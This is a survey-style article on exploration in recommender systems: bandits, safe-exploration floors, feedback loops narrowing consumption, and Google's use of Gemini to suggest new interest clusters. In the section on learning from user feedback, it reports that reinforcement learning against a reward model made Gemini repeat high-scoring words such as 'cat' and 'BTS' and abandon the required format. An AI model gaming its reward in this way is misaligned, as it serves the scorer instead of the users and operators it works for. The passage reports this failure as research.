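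Exploration also produces training data, and an ordinary A/B test misses this benefit for the same reason that it misses growth in the pool. If both groups' models learn from the same logs, the control group's model also learns from the treatment group's exploration. In an appendix, Su and colleagues describe an experiment that trains each group's model only on that group's own logs, so that any difference reflects how much the exploratory data help the model. Each model then has less data than in normal use, so the effect may differ in size on the full platform.

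### Choosing what to explore

The neural linear bandit assumes that the network's predictions are right on average, even when they are uncertain. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption failed on the short-video feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. The model predicted 4% too many clicks for videos in categories the user had recently seen, 15% too many for videos in unfamiliar categories, and 24% too many for the unfamiliar videos that a simple boost promoted. When the model has no data on a user's interest in a category, it bases its prediction on people who do watch that category, which is too optimistic for someone who has never chosen it. A boost then multiplies scores that are already too high.

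With an error of this size, the 0.45 in the example above would be 24% too high, and the unfamiliar video's true value would be about 0.36. The video would still come first 31% of the time, but each time it did, the loss in value would be 0.14 instead of 0.05.

When Fan and colleagues added random videos from unfamiliar categories to the candidates, neither the number of new categories users discovered (+0.12%) nor total views (−0.17%) changed significantly. They then tried videos from unfamiliar categories that the model had scored highly for the user in the past 30 days but that had never appeared on the page. Discovered categories rose by 3.47% and videos watched to the end by 2.62%. Nearly all the benefit went to the more active users, who build up more of these leftover candidates.

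This result is compatible with Su and colleagues' findings. Taobao split only its users and measured categories new to each of them, so its experiment would have missed growth in the shared pool. Recycling high scores also avoids the videos the model has the least data on, which item exploration is supposed to help. But the Taobao figures show why a platform shouldn't expect much from extra exposure while its model scores unfamiliar content inaccurately.

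Pinterest's experience supports the same conclusion. Gudmundsson and colleagues tracked how much new content entered and passed each stage of the system. In the section that recommends images related to the one on screen, plenty of new content reached the ranking model, which placed most of it too low. In search, new content was held back earlier, at retrieval. So they changed the whole pipeline. They gave unexplored content its own index, added features based on what an image shows, and randomly hid items' past popularity during training so that the models relied on it less.

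In the related-images section, better ranking features raised engagement with under-explored content by 18.5%, and the separate index raised it by 16.9%. A simple bonus for items with few showings added 3.1%, and replacing it with a neural linear bandit added another 5.3%. Fairer predictions and better access therefore did more than deliberately showing uncertain items, although each figure combines the gains from successive launches and depends partly on their order. Across the site, the number of new items that built a solid record within 28 days rose by 41% from 2024 to 2025, and the number of successful content providers rose by 99%. These are year-on-year comparisons, so other changes at Pinterest may have contributed.

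### Limiting the losses

A platform that can't trust its predictions about new items may want a guarantee that exploring them won't reduce performance too much. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) define a policy as safe if it earns at least 95% of what the existing one earns. In simulations built from a collection of labelled documents, they trained policies on old logs and added the entropy bonus from the 2021 experiments. With 8,000 familiar items and 2,000 new ones, the policies from both standard training methods fell below the 95% threshold in all 30 runs, whether the existing policy was poor, medium or nearly optimal, and earned 56% to 84% as much as the existing policy.

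A cautious version, which checks a pessimistic estimate of its performance against the floor, never fell below it. But where the existing policy was nearly optimal, this version gave new items only 1.1% of recommendations. Kiyohara and colleagues therefore let the system update a few times, so that a later version could fall below the floor if earlier ones had exceeded it by enough. If the floor is 95 and the first version scores 100, the second can score 90 and the average is still 95. With five updates, the share of new items rose to 2.4%, though two of the 30 runs fell below the floor.

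They also tested a much simpler rule, which follows the existing policy 95% of the time and picks a new item at random otherwise. Even if every new item were worthless, this rule would lose only 5% of earnings. Where the existing policy was nearly optimal, the rule gave new items 5% of recommendations, about twice the adaptive method's share. It kept 97.8% of the earnings and never fell below the floor. The adaptive method did better where the existing policy was poor, giving new items 10.8% of recommendations and earning slightly more than the existing policy. For a mature platform whose recommendations are already good, a small fixed share of exploration, such as a reserved slot, may be simpler and safer.

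## Can a recommender find interests that its own data do not show?

From 2024, Chi, Minmin Chen and colleagues used language models, which learn from large collections of text, to suggest topics that users had not watched before. They argued that a recommender trained on its own logs is bad at predicting interests it has never tested. Much of the data a recommender learns from can result from its own recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that 80% of nearly 97 billion viewing hours on Netflix came from the service's recommendations.

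### Do feedback loops narrow what people see?

The Google papers cite a simulation by Chaney and colleagues that compared how much users' choices overlapped with how much they would overlap under ideal recommendations. When a recommender trained only once, overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained after every round, overlap kept growing beyond that level for every method except random recommendation. Users whose choices came to overlap most with those of their nearest neighbour generally benefited least from the system. But overlap does not show whether any one user's interests are narrow, since two people with broad tastes can watch the same videos.

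Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, measured how varied each user's consumption was in a simulation built on real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. At each choice, a simulated user took a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chose independently. Users who took more recommendations had more varied consumption than those who took fewer. But at any given probability, users' consumption became less varied over time with every recommender. A study that compares heavy and light users of recommendations at one moment could therefore appear to show that recommendations broaden tastes, even while everyone's consumption is becoming less varied.

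The recommender may not be the main cause of that decline. Barlacchi and colleagues found that how likely simulated users were to take recommendations mainly affected the level of variety and had little effect on how it changed afterwards. Even when these users chose independently, 80% of their options were globally popular items or items they had chosen before, which could narrow consumption without any recommender.

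Evidence from real platforms is mixed. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that replacing Netflix's recommender with matrix factorisation, an older method, would cut engagement by 4%, while recommending popular titles instead would cut it by 12%. Either change would also make viewing less diverse. On these estimates, better personalisation broadens viewing compared with cruder systems. But the estimates come from a statistical model, and five of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it. A comparison between systems also can't show whether a person's viewing becomes less varied over the years.

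The sleep-reminder experiment that Luo and colleagues studied gives better evidence that a recommender can miss an interest. Each user received at most one boosted video, on a platform that shows the average user about 400 a day, yet the mix of videos in their feeds differed over the following eight weeks. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the videos supplying data that the recommender had lacked. As this explanation predicts, celebrity content increased most for users who had seen a moderate amount of it before (by 1.1% to 1.7%) and hardly at all for those who had seen the most, but the differences between these groups were not statistically significant.

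Users became more likely to watch what the system showed them in almost every category, which fits better targeting. If the celebrity videos had worked as advertising, the increase should have been mainly in celebrity content and related categories. Luo and colleagues can't rule out that the videos made people fonder of the app in general. The ranking model also uses the time of day, so part of the shift may reflect what it usually shows at night, when these users were now watching more. The feeds did not clearly become more varied, since games and anime gained at the expense of categories such as books, cars and news.

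None of this establishes that feedback loops steadily narrow what people watch on real platforms. But even without such narrowing, outside knowledge can be useful as long as people have interests their recommender has not detected. The sleep-reminder experiment supports the weaker claim that people have such interests.

### Looking up the next interest

In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier exploration methods stay inside the feedback loop because they train on interest changes already in the logs. Suppose a platform has almost never shown astronomy videos to people who watch cooking videos. Its logs then contain hardly any cooking viewers who took up astronomy, so a model trained on those logs is unlikely to suggest it to them. A language model may have learned a connection between the two interests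 from text written outside the platform.

This argument somewhat overstates the limits of ordinary exploration. A bandit that favours uncertain topics, such as the neural linear bandit, can recommend astronomy without any such example, and doing so creates a new record. But it has little information for choosing among hundreds of untested topics, most of which the viewer will not like, and a language model could shorten that search.

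The 2024 system first sorts videos into clusters by content, unlike the 2021 experiments, whose 10,000 clusters grouped items by shared audience. It represents each video's title, hashtags, images and sound as a list of 256 numbers, then groups videos with similar lists into four levels of clusters, from broad topics to specific ones. The second level has 761 clusters, each with a set of keywords.

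The system then describes a user by two recently watched clusters. With 761 clusters, there are 761 × 761 = 579,121 ordered pairs, few enough for Google's language model Gemini to process them all in advance. For each pair, Gemini predicts a new cluster that a user with that history might enjoy next.

To teach Gemini this task, Wang and colleagues collected from the logs about 250,000 cases in which someone who had watched videos from two clusters went on to enjoy a third. In the paper's example, the two are about buses and tropical fruit, and the third is about sharks and other sea life. For each of the 761 possible answers, the researchers kept the 10 most frequent pairs, which made 7,610 examples. When they picked the same number at random instead, Gemini gave a few answers far too often. After about 2,000 training steps on the balanced set, over 99% of its answers exactly matched the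 description of an existing cluster. Its accuracy on cases held out from training peaked at about 3,000 steps, so they used that version.

Gemini takes a few hours to answer for every pair, and the system stores the answers in a table. When someone opens the app, it samples two videos from the past 30 days of viewing, finds their clusters and looks up the new one. An ordinary recommender then picks videos from the new cluster $C$ by rescaling its usual probabilities:

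$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in C}\pi(b\mid s)}\quad\text{for } a\in C$$

If three videos have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and only the last two belong to the cluster, their probabilities are rescaled to 73% and 27%. The language model chooses the topic, but a model trained on the logs still chooses the video, without favoring videos that have no record.

Two clusters also describe only a small part of a person's interests. In the tuning examples, the new cluster only has to differ from the two in the pair, so Gemini may well output a topic the user already watches.

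Even so, in live tests on a short-video platform with billions of users, the system had a higher new-to-user share than any of the existing recommenders in the comparison. Users responded positively to its suggestions about as often as to those from recommenders that exploit known tastes. The most informative comparison is with a bandit that chose from the same tree of clusters and also left the choice of videos to an ordinary recommender. The language model did better than the bandit on both measures, and more of its users watched videos from a wide range of clusters within a week.

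Total watch time and the number of users who watched for at least 10 minutes also rose. But Wang and colleagues present most of these results only as charts of relative change, so a doubling of the new-to-user share would look the same whether it went from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

### Learning from users' reactions

Google put the system into regular use, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* that for some pairs, Gemini named topics with no logical connection to the user's interests, which made users less satisfied. They first trained it on more examples from the logs, but this did not change the novelty measures in live tests. Gemini also repeated its training examples about 40% of the time, so adding more risked making its suggestions more like what the platform already recommended.

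They then tried reinforcement learning from user feedback. They trained one model to predict how users would react to a suggestion, then trained Gemini to make suggestions that this model scored highly. After 5,000 steps, the share of answers in the correct format had fallen from over 99% to 2%. Gemini kept repeating words such as "cat", "toys" and "BTS" (a Korean pop group) because they scored well. The scoring model captured some of what users liked but didn't require answers to describe an existing cluster.

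The version that worked keeps the two tasks separate. The original model generates five times as many suggestions as before, with more randomness, and a second model picks the best. The second model only selects, so it can't make the first repeat "cat". Suppose each suggestion has a 20% chance of suiting the user and the second model always identifies one that does. Choosing from five independent suggestions would then raise the chance of a good one from 20% to 67% ($1-0.8^5$).

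The second model learns from the combined reactions of users who had the same pair of clusters and received the same suggestion, which reduces the noise in individual clicks. For example, people who watched visual effects and dogs responded better to wildlife than to boats. In live tests, users responded more positively to the selected suggestions than to those from the recommenders that exploit known tastes, and they engaged with more clusters. The share of suggestions that were new to the user fell slightly but was still the highest on the platform. The number of clusters users engaged with grew more among very active users, possibly because they gave more of the feedback.

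### Serendipity closer to home

*Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) describes a system in which Gemini analyzes the videos themselves. Given four frames from a video the user has engaged with, Gemini describes the content step by step and names a cluster to try next. In offline tests, using frames instead of text made Gemini much better at predicting which clusters users had gone on to enjoy.

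This paper defines serendipity differently from Chen and colleagues in 2021. A suggestion is serendipitous here if it comes from a different cluster than the current video but from the same broader topic. If baking and barbecue are separate clusters within food, a barbecue video is serendipitous after a baking video, even for someone who watches barbecue every day. An astronomy video would not count even if the viewer enjoyed it, though it would clearly have met the 2021 definition.

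The definition of novelty changed too, as the table shows.

| Work | Term | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2021) | Novelty | Items that few users have consumed |
| Chen and colleagues (2021) | Serendipity | Items the user likes from outside every topic in their history |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) and Wang and colleagues (April 2025) | Novelty | Items from clusters the user has never engaged with |
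| Wang and colleagues (June 2025) | Novelty | Items that no other recommender on the platform suggested |
| Wang and colleagues (June 2025) | Serendipity | Items from a different cluster within the same broader topic as the current video |
| *Bursting Filter Bubble* (February 2025) | Serendipity | Items the user clicks, from a category not shown to them in their last 10 days of visits |

The video system scored highest on its own measure of novelty, but the score measures how much the system adds to the platform's other recommenders rather than to a user's interests. The system also increased the number of people who used the platform for more than 10 minutes a day.

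Some evidence supports staying close to the current topic. On this platform, users were more satisfied with videos from a neighbouring cluster than with videos from the same cluster. But the researchers do not report how satisfied users were with videos from distant topics, so this result doesn't show that near neighbours are the best place to explore. And because they tuned Gemini only on successful moves to neighbouring clusters, the system will probably find few of the distant interests treated as valuable in the 2021 work.

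The system also does little for obscure videos. To finish a full run within 12 hours, Gemini processes only the most popular videos, which make up 80% of what users see. The system uses these as the starting points for its suggestions, so it can still recommend a little-seen video, but it has nothing to suggest to someone who has just watched one. New videos would still need reserved slots, like those Su and colleagues tested, to get their first viewers.

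### How far outside the loop?

All three Google systems learn from interests that users took up on the platform, and earlier recommendations influenced which interests those were. Balancing the examples gives rare topics more weight, but it can't add examples of a change of interest that never happened.

Still, the 7,610 examples in the 2024 system cover at most 1.3% of the possible pairs, so most of Gemini's answers must come from general knowledge or from extending patterns in the examples. Wang and colleagues interpret its low accuracy on held-out cases as a sign that it relies on general knowledge. Low accuracy could also mean that its suggestions are poor, although users' positive responses in the live tests suggest otherwise.

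The April 2025 version adds its own feedback loop, because its second model learns from reactions to Gemini's suggestions, which Wang and colleagues describe as independent of the system's behaviour. If Gemini never suggests astronomy to people who watch cooking videos, the model gets no reactions showing that they would have liked it.

General knowledge may also make users' choices more alike, even as it widens each person's range. Everyone with the same two clusters shares a table entry, so with a billion users, each entry would serve about 1,700 people on average. None of the three papers measures whether users' choices come to overlap more, as they did in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues.

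### Other sources of knowledge

Taobao's system, described in *Bursting Filter Bubble*, uses outside judgement to label its training data. A small language model writes the title of a product that might surprise and please a shopper. More powerful language models score these titles from 1 to 6, people judge the close cases, and the small model learns to prefer the better titles. This training did not collapse as Google's did. Two likely reasons are that it limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and that a separate search step matches the titles to real products, so they don't have to be worded exactly.

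In a two-week live test, the share of recommendations that counted as serendipitous rose from 18.3% to 24.0%, and clicks on them rose by about 30%, while the total number of purchases fell by 0.7%. Over four months, users who received serendipity enhancements made 1% more purchases than users who received none, and the number who scrolled past 200 items was 3% higher. But the live tests defined serendipity more loosely than the training did, counting even a familiar kind of product if it came from a new brand or seller. The people who judged the close cases also had to guess what would surprise someone else.

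*Don't Waste It* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, instead uses categories set by people to get more out of existing logs. Its recommender has a separate small component, called a head, for each of eight broad categories, such as music and gaming. All the heads share one summary of the user's history, but each learns to rank only items in its own category, so a dominant interest is less likely to drown out a minor one.

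The researchers identified 283,497 users who took up a category absent from their earlier history. In the setup that helped these users most, the heads improved a standard ranking score by 10.2% for them, compared with 9.6% for all users. The gap was widest in another setup, where the gains were 9.9% and 8.5%. This was an offline test, so it could count only new interests that people had found anyway. The categories help the model use its evidence better but add no new evidence about the user.

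Data from other services can provide evidence of interests that a recommender's own data do not show. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, asked 15 people to download their own records from Google, Amazon and Twitter. A language model used these records to find 10 YouTube videos that fitted each person's viewing habits and 10 that explored possible new interests. Participants judged the videos without knowing which data the model had used to choose them. They wanted to watch 45.3% of the exploratory suggestions when the model used only YouTube data, and 58.3% when it used data from all the services. For the videos that fitted known habits, the figure rose only from 61.5% to 64.6%.

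The gain was larger for exploratory suggestions, as one would expect if the other services held evidence of interests missing from YouTube. Much of that evidence also depends less on recommendations, since people type their own searches. But the researchers call their results preliminary, and if everyone judged all 10 exploratory videos, the improvement is about 20 more welcome suggestions out of 150.

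This approach also gives up the main strength of a large platform, its data on what millions of similar people enjoyed. Wang and colleagues see the two kinds of data as complementary. They acknowledge that few people will bother to export their records, and that an AI company receiving all of a person's records could have more information about that person than any single platform has now. They expect models that run on people's own devices to reduce that risk.
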